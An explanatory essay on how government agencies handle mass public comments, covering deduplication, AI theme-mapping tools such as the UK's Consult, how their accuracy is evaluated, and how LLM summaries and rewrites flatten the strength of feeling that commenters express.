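Balla and colleagues, in *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, distinguish between mass comment campaigns, falsely attributed comments and computer-generated comments. The FCC docket had all three. A neighbour who sends the residents' letter under her own name is taking part in a mass campaign without deceiving anyone.

ACUS kept these categories apart in its 2021 recommendation. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that it told agencies to welcome a campaign's letter as a single comment with many signatures, and to consider other ways of displaying identical comments online. An agency might post one representative copy, or only the passages that differ from it. The second option would keep Ruth's 27 words on the website. ACUS also advised agencies to explain publicly what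 they leave off it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible. It also said that people who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to ask the agency to remove those comments from the online docket or make them anonymous. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) lists deduplication software and reCAPTCHA, which screens out automated visitors, among the tools ACUS discussed.

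While ACUS was still drafting, a coalition of pro-democracy groups said in a statement published by Free Press that they welcomed its attempt to distinguish real comments from fake ones but feared the text would "denigrate mass-public comments as disruptive". A single comment with 10,200 signatures preserves the size of the campaign but leaves no room for additions, so a group that follows the advice exactly gives its members no place to say what they personally stand to lose.

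Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) announced a new ACUS project on how agencies process comments, including their use of AI tools. ACUS asked the public for views on the project in October 2026, and its members are due to vote on the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028.

### Effort as a costly signal

Economists call an action a costly signal when it takes so much effort or money that only people with a strong enough reason will do it, so an observer can infer the reason from the action. A reader can infer more from a personal letter, which may take an evening to write, than from a form letter, which takes a few seconds to send.

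Suppose 1,000 people oppose the night flights, with intensities, |*u*|, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person acts only if their intensity is greater than the effort of acting, measured on the same scale. The effort values here are invented.

| Action | Cost | People who do it | Their average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a form letter | 0.05 | 950 | 0.525 |
| Write a personal letter unaided | 0.6 | 400 | 0.8 |
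| Write a personal letter with AI | 0.1 | 900 | 0.55 |

Readers can assume that someone who writes a personal letter unaided cares a good deal. If AI cuts the effort of writing one to 0.1, a personal letter is hardly better evidence of strong feeling than a form letter. Readers who don't know that the effort has fallen will see 900 personal letters and wrongly credit all their authors with an average intensity of 0.8.

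The table also uses the same level of effort for everyone, but writing is harder for some people than for others. Suppose Ruth's intensity is 0.9, but she is short of sleep and finds formal English hard, so the effort of writing a letter is 1 for her. She won't write without help, but she will if AI reduces the effort to 0.2. Easier drafting therefore makes each letter weaker evidence of strong feeling, but it also lets in some people with very strong feelings who would otherwise have found writing too hard.

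### Comments drafted with AI

In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested whether AI help opens public commenting to more people. In a survey experiment, participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, one group with an LLM and the other unaided. Those who used the LLM found the writing easier, whatever their education, but did not report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

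In the second part of the study, reviewers consistently rated the comments written with AI as higher quality. No educational group improved more than the others, but Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may matter most to less-educated people, whose comments policymakers might otherwise not take seriously.

The assisted participants found the task easier and produced comments that were rated higher, but they understood no more. Assistance therefore helps access but makes a well-written comment a less reliable sign of commitment. Higher ratings also do not show that the comments still express what their authors wanted to say. LLM rewriting tends to neutralise tone, so an assistant might turn "we would have to move" into a sentence about community impact. Researchers could test for this by recording each participant's stance and intensity before drafting starts, then asking readers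 to estimate both from the finished comment.

A related risk is that the assistant supplies the reasons. Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with what real commenters had written. The models mostly made the points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of labour unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to write as a particular kind of person. Ruth would give the assistant her own reason, but someone who types only "write a comment against night flights" may send the regulator an argument that a trade association has already made.

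There is little evidence on how many real comments are AI-written. Originality.ai, which sells AI-detection software, examined comments on a 2025 Education Department proceeding about student aid. *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)* reports that the company rated 30% of them "Likely AI". The company has an interest in a high figure, and detectors make mistakes. The label also covers very different cases, from a parent who asked a chatbot to tidy a paragraph to a script that wrote a comment for an invented person. AI-written comments may still have value. Spangher and colleagues found that commenters bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and they reject the common belief that low-quality input swamps comment periods.

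AI can also make duplicate removal less effective. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that malicious actors can now produce unique letters from fake constituents on a massive scale. An honest campaign could also produce unique letters by having a chatbot reword the residents' letter for each member. Exact matching would then find no duplicates, and a 95% threshold might miss many of the reworded versions, so one campaign could look like 10,200 people who had each written their own letter.

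Lowering the similarity threshold would detect more reworded copies, but it would also group in comments from people who have nothing to do with the campaign. If Dale and Ruth had written separately, a low enough threshold would merge their comments and might keep only Dale's.

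## Sorting comments into themes and counting them

After removing duplicates, staff or software sort the remaining comments by subject, a step called theme mapping. People did this long before AI. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, a regulation professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories. Language models have made this step much faster without changing the method.

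Consult, a British government tool, is an unusually well-documented example. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built it because departments run 500 to 600 consultations a year and sometimes pay consultants up to £100,000 to analyse one. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult*, the team is testing the tool on a few live consultations and plans to offer it more widely in 2027.

### How Consult sorts responses

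DSIT's *Consult*, a technical record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, lists six tasks for the language model, which at that time was OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. Rewrite the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own, with background from the consultation document.
2. Label each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. Go through the responses in batches, using the labels to form the batches, and list the themes in each one.
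4. Merge similar themes from different batches into a much shorter list.
5. Reword the themes to remove language that implies agreement or disagreement.
6. Compare every response with the final list and assign the themes that apply, giving a reason. A response can receive several themes or none.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe two points at which staff review and correct the model's work. Before the model assigns any themes, policy officials read the short list of themes, the longer list behind it and some sample responses. They can merge, split, add or rename themes. Afterwards, reviewers see each response next to a list of tick boxes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and correct any they disagree with. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up.

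Consult draws its themes from every response, whereas human analysts usually draw theirs from a sample. Guidance at the UK's Department for Transport recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including it. Reading every response therefore makes minority views more likely to be found, although the merging in the fourth task can still remove them.

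### Ones and zeros

Suppose the airport regulator uses a tool like Consult and its final list includes noise at night, effects on health, and trade. The tool's output for four of the comments might look like this:

| Comment | Noise at night | Effects on health | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale: "The planes can be a bit noisy." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A neighbour: "Noise probably isn't great for people's health." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
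| Ruth: her son's seizures, and having to move | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The flower importer: stock wilts in the afternoon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

Ruth's row in the table is identical to the neighbour's, even though every tick is correct, because the table has no column for how much anyone cares. A desperate comment and a mild one each add one to a theme's count.

The agree or disagree label from the second task does not distinguish Dale from Ruth, because both disagree with the proposal. The fifth task also removes a possible clue to how strongly people feel. If the model had first proposed a theme called "unbearable noise", the rewording would probably turn it into "noise at night". When the Scottish officials asked for changes to their themes, an engineer used Consult to keep the wording neutral in each new version.

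Neutral wording lets supporters and opponents who raise the same subject share a theme, and it keeps the tool from nudging officials towards one side. DSIT's own examples, for a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, include "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling". But a reader who sees only that 40% of responses mentioned freedom of choice can't tell how many of those people were angry, or even which side they were on.

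The original responses stay in the system, and officials can open them from the dashboard. An official who clicks on "effects on health" might well come across Ruth's letter. This is easy when the theme has two letters, but when it has 2,000, the official has to pick some to read and can't tell from the totals which ones to pick.

### The Scottish evaluation

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received over 2,000 responses to six open questions, according to the UK government's announcement, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Six Scottish officials split the responses between them and checked every one.

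Makinson and colleagues scored Consult with F1, a common measure of how well a set of labels matches a reference set, which here was the reviewers' corrected themes. It combines two fractions. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and recall is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

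In the evaluation's worked example, Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer decides it should have A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are right, so precision is 1. It finds two of the three correct themes, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.8. The average F1 over all responses was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of them.

The average F1 score can be high even when the tool completely misses a minority view. Suppose the tool ticks "noise at night" for the 300 people who wrote much as Dale did and the ten who wrote much as Ruth did, but misses "effects on health" in all ten comments like Ruth's. The 300 score 1 and the ten score 2/3, so the average is 0.989, even though the medical reason is missing from the results. Even a perfect score would not show whether strength of feeling had survived, because F1 only compares which themes were ticked.

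Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers depend more on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, and the ranking changed little after review. On most questions, the average theme moved less than one place. Some changes could still matter to a reader. On the second question, Consult's top two themes had 318 and 277 responses, but after review they had 250 and 329 and swapped places. On four of the six questions, one theme moved at least four places, and on two of those it moved five.

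Reviewers and Consult differed most in their use of the label "Other", meant for responses whose reason was not on the list. Consult used it 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers said they used it when the list lacked a theme they considered important, when they overlooked a theme that was there, or when they needed somewhere to put responses with a negative sentiment.

In the third explanation, reviewers could see that some people were unhappy, but the neutral list gave them no way to record it. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Some of these responses may have expressed strong feeling with little argument, though Makinson and colleagues do not say how many of the 793 uses of "Other" fell under each explanation. Negative sentiment is also only a rough sign of intensity. Still, 793 uses of a catch-all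 label are a sign that the list left things out.

The reviewers often felt, when they looked back at the responses they had marked "Other", that the original long list had covered them. They concluded that they should have trusted the list more and changed it less. Some of the missing reasons had therefore been on the list until somebody shortened it. The officials' changes could also add detail. They split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each one, because they knew that the policy decision would depend on those differences.

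Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said the government was confident it had "heard the strong views expressed by respondents". That may be true, since officials read every response during the trial. But according to the same announcement, Consult will soon handle major consultations without anyone reviewing each response. Officials will then depend much more on the themes and totals, which don't distinguish strong views from weak ones.

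### Reviewers who saw the AI's answers first

The reviewers in Scotland started with Consult's ticks already on the form and decided whether to change them, usually in well under a minute. A reviewer who clicked "save" without reading would have given Consult a perfect score. Even careful people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Results from another British tool suggest that its measured accuracy depends on whether people see the AI's choices before assigning themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a system that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute and has used on about 200,000 responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when compared with themes that people had assigned without seeing the AI's choices, and 0.93 when people started from those choices and corrected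 them.

Anchoring may not explain the whole gap between the two tests. They used different questions, the people who corrected the AI's choices knew the policy area, and some of the reference labels in the blind test came from crowdsourced workers. But the developers name anchoring as a risk when people correct the AI's choices, which is how the Scottish study produced its score of 0.76. Consult might have scored lower if it had been compared with people who worked without its help.

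A perfect score is not a realistic target, because people disagree too. Makinson and colleagues report that in an earlier test two human reviewers chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time, with an F1 of 0.81 between them. DSIT reports the same 62% agreement between two policy advisers who each labelled 200 responses to three questions. A senior adviser then supplied the answers that DSIT treated as correct. The two advisers matched those answers 70% to 73% of the time, and the AI matched them 62% of the time. Once partial matches counted, the AI did roughly as well as one of the two advisers. It also made none of the clerical errors that affected about 2.5% of the human labels.

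Consult compares more favourably with human agreement in later evaluations. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult's F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The team concluded that agreement was higher between Consult and a person than between two people.

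The design makes that result likely even if Consult is no better than a person. Both reviewers began with Consult's ticks. Suppose each independently changes a quarter of the answers. Each then matches Consult 75% of the time, but both leave a given answer unchanged only about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). Unless they often make identical changes, they will match each other less than either matches Consult. In a fairer test, two people would label the answers without seeing Consult's ticks, and the researchers would then compare all three sets.

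### Rare themes and personal answers

The benefits evaluation also tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes. The average theme moved half a place, and none moved more than three. But the team left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, because a small change in a rare theme can shift its rank a lot. The team also said that rare themes would affect the overall interpretation less than common ones.

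That is a reasonable way to make a statistic more stable, but it leaves minority views out of the test. Ruth and the nine people like her make up 3.2% of the 310 opponents, so "Effects on health" would fall below the threshold. The tool could miss all ten letters without affecting the test result.

In both evaluations, reviewers added far more themes than they removed (19,047 against 6,498 in the benefits consultation), so Consult seems more likely to miss a theme than to add one that isn't there. Reviewers marked 4.5% of the answers "None of the above", which suggests the list of themes covered most of what people wrote. That rate and Consult's accuracy were almost the same for people with and without a disability.

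The weakest results came from a separate set of answers that people sent through a campaign website. One of the website's three questions asked how losing PIP, a disability benefit, would affect the person's life or someone they cared for. In the round with two reviewers, Consult's F1 on the campaign answers was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other. The reviewers' F1 against each other was only slightly higher, at about 0.48.

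An answer to that question might cover food, heating, travel and despair in one paragraph, and two careful readers could divide it into themes differently. If so, theme mapping is least reliable on the writing that best conveys what is at stake. The three questions' combined scores can't confirm this, because the other two questions invited people to add anything else. In a later round with a single reviewer, the score rose to about 0.86. Staff may have improved the themes in the meantime, but such a large rise also makes both figures hard to rely on.

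The Department for Transport's tool does more to find rare views. As well as the main themes, it looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to the policy. Users can also ask it to flag responses that contain personal experiences or a disability perspective. Ruth's letter could be flagged for both, which would give an official a reason to open it, but neither feature measures how much she cares, and the tool still records each theme as 1 or 0.

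### Fifty thousand responses about water

Consult's largest published job was sorting responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. Horton (2025) reported in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator. According to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, sorting over 50,000 responses took about two hours and cost about £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

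Consult's F1 was 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The announcement also says that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two groups it could match and each group had only one.

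The Independent Water Commission (2025) published a summary that shows what theme counts look like to a reader. Some people had wanted to name a priority for the water system that was not among the options, and 361 written answers came in. The summary ranks the top five themes:

- Nationalisation, in 19% of responses
- Safe and clean water, in 16%
- Climate resilience, in 11%
- Holistic water management, in 10%
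- Regulation and accountability, in 9%

About 69 of the 361 answers mentioned nationalisation. Some of those people may have thought it a sensible reform, and others may have been furious about sewage in the river where their children swim, but their answers count equally in the ranking.

Water companies, regulators and campaign groups often sent the Commission long documents that did not follow its questionnaire, and its policy experts read these one by one. Most of the public's responses arrived as answers to set questions. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns, and where a campaign's questions matched the Commission's own, staff merged the answers into the main counts. Experts were therefore more likely to read a water company's strong concerns about a proposal in the original words than a swimmer's, which were more likely to reach them as part of a percentage.

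### Tools in US agencies

American agencies use similar tools, though they publish much less about how well the tools work. A 2022 law requires agencies to list their uses of AI, but the entries are short.

SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes how two agencies use AI to sort comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Dale and Ruth would get the same label from the CDC's system. Transportation's sentiment label might separate them, but only if the tone of their comments reflects how much they care.

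The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, gives a little more detail in its inventory. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* says that manual review takes a great deal of analysts' time, and that the CDC team combined topic modelling, which groups texts by subject, with sentiment analysis. For another CDC tool that groups comments by topic, HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* says that staff still review every comment by hand afterwards. This review matters more for intensity than any feature of the software, because a person who reads Ruth's letter will notice her son's epilepsy however the software labels it.

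HHS has also retired a tool that went further. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, a language model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent (such as asking a question or making a suggestion) and wrote first-draft summaries for each topic.

The Department of Energy's PermitAI helps with environmental reviews of projects such as pipelines. It can sort, summarise and group public comments. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an advocacy group, accepts that this may save agencies time but objects that comments "are not just data points to be processed". The Department of the Interior (2024) reported in its AI compliance plan that it was also working with other agencies on ways to improve comment processing.

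These environmental reviews often involve an extra step that can separate a commenter's feeling from their reason. A white paper from the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) on processing comments with AI calls this step "bracketing". Software or staff divide a letter into passages that each express a distinct idea, then assign each passage to a subject. Ruth's sentence about seizures might go to a health specialist and "We would have to move" to someone who studies housing. "Please don't do this" gives a specialist nothing to assess, so it might not go to anyone. Each specialist would receive an accurate extract, but no one would see how much Ruth is asking for in the whole letter.

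At a panel covered by Government Executive in July 2026, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could deliberately misuse an AI system by instructing it to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. Skerry reports in *Don't Believe the Hype* that the White House budget office has explored using AI to sort comments into "buckets" by topic. Skerry's organisation, the advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, but Skerry treats sorting with thorough human checks as less alarming than the Department of Government Efficiency's plan to automate much of the process.

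Less is public about how lawmakers use AI on the letters they receive, partly because the inventory law covers agencies and not Congress. Skerry describes a bill, H.R. 67, that would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments, but the bill would not govern congressional mailrooms. The mail tallies that congressional staff already keep omit how strongly people feel, as Consult's do, with or without AI.

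### Too much weight on numbers

A summary that shows only how many people raised each theme can lead readers to treat the most common view as the strongest argument. Language models can make the same mistake.

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) compared a final rule drafted by a generative AI model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model's policy recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on the strength of their evidence and reasoning. Its explanations were also thinner than those agencies normally provide. Raso concluded that such models were not ready to draft rules, but thought them more promising for summarising comments, since they could save staff time and make important comments less likely to go unnoticed.

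Raso compared a single rule, using a model from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. Giving weight to the number of comments is still a mistake worth guarding against, because the law forbids it and campaigns can exploit it. A model that did so would favor the 10,200 people who sent the residents' form letter against the airport's night flights, and the author of a script that sent 7.7 million comments, whatever the merits of their arguments.

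Giving more weight to numbers helps people who feel strongly only if there are many of them. Ruth and the nine others like her are disadvantaged first when the tool records their letters as ten ordinary objections, and again when the reader gives most attention to the longest column.

The Department for Transport tries to prevent this with guidance on how its analysts write. Because respondents are self-selected, the department prefers "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt". It also reminds analysts that a common theme does not necessarily deserve more influence over the policy. But "a dominant view" could mean 40% or 90% of respondents, and it doesn't show how strongly anyone held that view.

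### Why ordinary code should do the counting

Language models are unreliable at counting how many people raised each theme in a long list of comments, so officials who skip the table of ones and zeros and give a model the whole docket may get wrong counts.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model a set of people's preferences and asked questions of increasing difficulty. The easiest were about where an option stood in one person's ranking. Others were about whether a person preferred one option to another, or how many people did. Accuracy fell as the number of people or options grew from 100 to 200, even on questions about a single ranking or a single pair. The models made almost no mistakes on those questions with up to 100 entries but began to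 fail at 200.

The researchers then let the models write and run programs. On questions with a definite answer, this removed every error caused by the size of the list. The models could write a correct counting program even when they could not count reliably by reading.

Newer models will probably handle longer lists, but there is little reason to depend on that. It is better for the model to read one comment at a time and mark its themes, and for ordinary code to count them. Code gives the same total every time, and anyone can check it. It can also count distinct texts and senders separately, so that the residents' campaign appears both as one letter and as 10,200 people.

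Adding up the ticks exactly doesn't correct the wrong ones. In the Scottish example, Consult ticked one theme 318 times where the reviewers ended up with 250, and code would still have reported 318. The Department for Transport gives its users a margin of error around each percentage, calculated by resampling the responses. This margin shows how much the result might vary with a different set of respondents, but it doesn't account for a theme that the AI consistently misses.

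Hosseini and colleagues also tested the models on questions that the data could not answer, and code did not help with these. For example, they asked which of two bundles a person preferred when the person had ranked only individual items and neither bundle was clearly better. The correct answer was that it was impossible to tell. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. When they used code, they got every such question wrong because they wrote the assumption into the program.

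"How many of these people feel strongly?" is often a question of that kind. The researchers used ranked lists, not letters, so the comparison is loose, but the same thing could easily happen with a docket. A model might write a program that counts every comment containing "strongly" or "outraged". The program would run without errors and return an exact number, but that number would not include Ruth, who uses neither word.

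## How rewriting by a language model changes tone

After sorting and counting the comments, staff or an LLM writes a summary of them. Even if the counts are exact and the list of reasons is complete, the official's sense of how strongly people feel still depends on the summary's verbs and adjectives, which the commenters did not choose.

### Three letters in one sentence

Suppose the airport docket includes these three letters. Dale and Ruth wrote the first two, and a bus driver wrote the third.

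> I'd rather keep the night closure. The planes can be a bit noisy.
>
> Please don't do this. We live under the flight path, my son has epilepsy, and a broken night brings on his seizures. We would have to move.
>
> I drive a school bus at six in the morning. If I can't sleep I will hand in my notice, because I won't drive children half awake.

An LLM with instructions to write a neutral one-sentence summary might produce this:

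> Some residents expressed concerns about noise at night and its potential effects on sleep, health and quality of life.

Nothing in the summary is false, but a reader could not guess from it that anyone would move house or quit a job. Most of this loss comes from merging comments. One verb has to cover three people, and "pleaded" would be true of Ruth but not of Dale, so the safe choice is a verb mild enough for Dale. A writer who always chooses this way conveys the feeling of the mildest person in the group, and that person tends to be milder in a larger group. If intensities, |*u*|, fall at random between 0 and 1, their average is expected to be 0.5 whatever the size of the group, but the expected intensity of the mildest of *n* people is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 0.25 for three people, 0.09 for ten and about 0.003 for 310.

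"Some" could mean three residents or three hundred, and it doesn't show how many were like Ruth and how many were like Dale. "Potential" makes the seizures Ruth described sound speculative, though they already happen when her son sleeps badly. Agencies don't have to answer purely speculative comments, so that word could keep her from getting a reply.

A calm summary can still convey how strongly people feel. For example, "One resident finds the planes a bit noisy, a bus driver would quit, and one family would have to move" is one word longer than the LLM's sentence. However, it leaves out the epilepsy, and no writer could include a separate clause for each of 310 people.

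Merging is probably the most important cause of softened wording in summaries of large dockets, but this is still conjecture because experiments on tone have mostly given a model one text at a time. *CLEAR* (2025), which examined how LLMs rewrite arguments to improve them, offers a hint. The rewritten texts were shorter, but their sentences were longer and often combined several of the original ones. They also left out many of the premises (the reasons offered for a claim) and many of the sentences that were not part of the argument, a category that would include "Please don't do this."

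Vague quantifiers are easier to fix. *REFER* (2025) describes a chain of prompts in which an LLM classifies how common each opinion is, writes a summary, compares the summary with those frequencies, and revises it to match. This could stop a model from writing "many" where "few" would be right. But it checks only prevalence, so "ten residents expressed health concerns" could match the frequencies even if all ten had written that they would have to move.

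### Rephrased tweets

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal compared 50,000 tweets about climate change with LLM rephrasings, each of which rewrote a single tweet and was supposed to keep its meaning. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports that strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral with every model and prompt the researchers tried, including prompts to preserve the original sentiment. Amazon product reviews shifted in the same way. When the researchers repeated earlier studies of public feeling about climate change using the rephrased tweets, they got notably different results.

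Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment* describes an earlier version of the work, in which GPT-4 rephrased the tweets and a program called VADER scored their sentiment. Negative tweets moved further towards neutral than positive ones. In a docket, the same imbalance would mainly soften comments opposing a rule, which are often the majority. Of the 182 comments that Kim and colleagues took from two US dockets, 143 opposed the proposal.

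These results establish the direction of the shift, but with 50,000 tweets even a shift too small for a reader to notice would be statistically significant. VADER, the scoring method, uses a list of words rated positive or negative, and it strengthens the score for capital letters and exclamation marks. A model that only tidied the punctuation of an angry tweet could therefore make its VADER score less negative.

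Sentiment and intensity can also change independently. If a model rephrased Ruth's letter but still mentioned the seizures and the move, the sentiment score might change while her strength of feeling remained obvious. If the model dropped the sentence about moving, the score might barely change, even though the letter would lose evidence of how strongly she feels.

Wang and colleagues proposed two corrections. One is a statistical model that estimates the original sentiment from the rephrased text. It may work for averages over thousands of tweets, but it can't recover a difference that the rewriting has erased. If Dale's letter and Ruth's both become "the resident expressed concerns about noise", the model will estimate the same sentiment for both. The other correction is fine-tuning, which here means further training the LLM to keep the emotion of human writing. ScienceBlog calls the early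 results promising. Fine-tuning is the better option for public comments because it acts before the information is lost.

The failed prompts need retesting on current models, which follow instructions much more reliably than GPT-4, released in 2023. Rephrasing is also easier than summarising a docket, because it doesn't require choosing which of several thousand people to leave out.

### Summaries of news articles

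Evidence on real summaries comes from news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the summary buttons built into three web browsers to produce 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets. GPT-5.2 then rated the anger and the fear in each article and summary as none, moderate or strong.

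On average, the browsers' summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it to only 2.3% of those that did not. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it, and introduced it more often, in 11.7% of those that did not.

| Browser | Summary sentences that the article supported | Angry articles toned down | Fearful articles toned down | Articles without fear that gained it |
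|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 73% | 27% | 6% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 42% | 17% | 14% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 53% | 20% | 15% |

Edge was the most accurate of the three summarisers and also removed the most anger. An agency that chose a summariser for its factual accuracy could therefore end up with the one that softens comments the most.

GPT-5.2's ratings agreed with human labels 80% of the time on anger and 74% on fear. A wrong rating of either the article or the summary can look like a change in emotion. This matters most for fear, where the rates of reduction and addition are close. The gap for anger is far too wide for random mistakes to explain.

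However, a summary can sound less angry than its source and still report the anger. "The residents are furious" is calmly worded, so a rater looking for anger in the wording might mark it as mild, but an official reading it would still learn how the residents feel. The 56.1% is the share of angry articles whose summaries sounded less angry. The share whose summaries misled readers about the strength of feeling could therefore be much smaller.

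Xia and colleagues also rated articles for "personal tone", a measure that may be more relevant to public comments. An article has a personal tone when the writer's opinions or human-interest details take precedence over the facts. In 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone, the summary was more impersonal. They count this as an improvement in journalistic quality, and for news it often is. But in a letter to a regulator, human-interest details such as Ruth's son may be the most useful part.

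When a language model rewrites text, anger may fade more than fear because it depends more on word choice. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes MALLET, a system that deliberately tones text down. MALLET replaced words such as "outrage" with words such as "reported". Anger's score fell from 0.34 to 0.24, or about 29%, on a classifier that divides a total probability of 1 among six emotions. Fear barely changed, because conflicts and disasters are frightening even in plain language. The score for joy rose mainly because the probability that anger lost had to go to some other emotion.

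If the same holds for public comments, a rewrite will preserve the strength of people's feelings better when they describe what they stand to lose than when they only say how angry they are. Ruth's "We would have to move" has no emotional word for a model to replace. A model could easily change a neighbour's "This is an outrage" to "objected". But describing a loss helps only if the description stays in the text, and a summary of a large docket leaves out most such details.

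### Instructions and training as causes

Officials have good reasons to ask for neutral summaries, but a model may respond by toning down the commenters' feelings as well as leaving out its own opinions. MALLET shows that a system designed to remove emotion can do so, but not how much softening the word "neutral" causes in an ordinary prompt. Deleting the word may help, but there is no good reason to expect that to solve the problem, since the tweets became more neutral even when the model was prompted to do the opposite.

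Researchers could test this directly with little effort by giving one model the same comments with two prompts that differ only in the word "neutral", then asking readers how strongly the commenters felt. Xia and colleagues could not make this comparison because the browsers' hidden instructions are proprietary. They list those instructions, the companies' safety policies and the design of the models as possible causes that future audits should test.

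Training is the other likely cause. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters prefer measured, polite answers, the model could use that tone in everything it writes. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, a set of lecture slides on LLM style, states that this kind of tuning exaggerates the habits that distinguish LLM prose from human prose. That claim is about style in general, so the link to softened emotion is an inference.

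Better evidence shows that training can produce an even tone when developers aim for one. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) presents NeutraSum, a news summariser trained to produce summaries closer to those of human experts and further from left-wing and right-wing wording. Its summaries relied less on emotional language. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning had the opposite effect, so training can evidently move tone either way. Neither result shows that ordinary training made the browsers soften the news. To show that, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after tuning.

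The NeutraSum experiment also shows that people soften the tone of what they summarise. The experts' summaries had the lowest sentiment scores of all the texts in the comparison, and the researchers treated them as the ideal. A calm tone is the norm among professional summarisers, and LLMs' training data includes a great deal of their work. An agency deciding whether to use an LLM should therefore compare the LLM's summary with the one a contractor would have written, as well as with the original letters. Another experiment on tweets would be less useful than a study comparing how much feeling staff and an LLM convey in summaries of the same docket.

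### Essays written with an LLM

Softening can also begin before a comment reaches the agency, when the commenter uses an LLM to write it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use an LLM as they liked. In the LLM group, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with the LLM, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

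Heavy LLM use was associated with a nearly 70% relative increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. If 30 of every 100 essays had been neutral without an LLM, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users were also significantly more likely to report that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

The study randomly assigned who could use the LLM, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. With only 27 heavy users, the size of the effect is also uncertain. The finding is still worrying for agencies because a neutral essay omits both the writer's position and how strongly they hold it. If an assistant turned Ruth's letter into a balanced discussion of night flights, even a perfect summary of the docket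 would not count her as an opponent.

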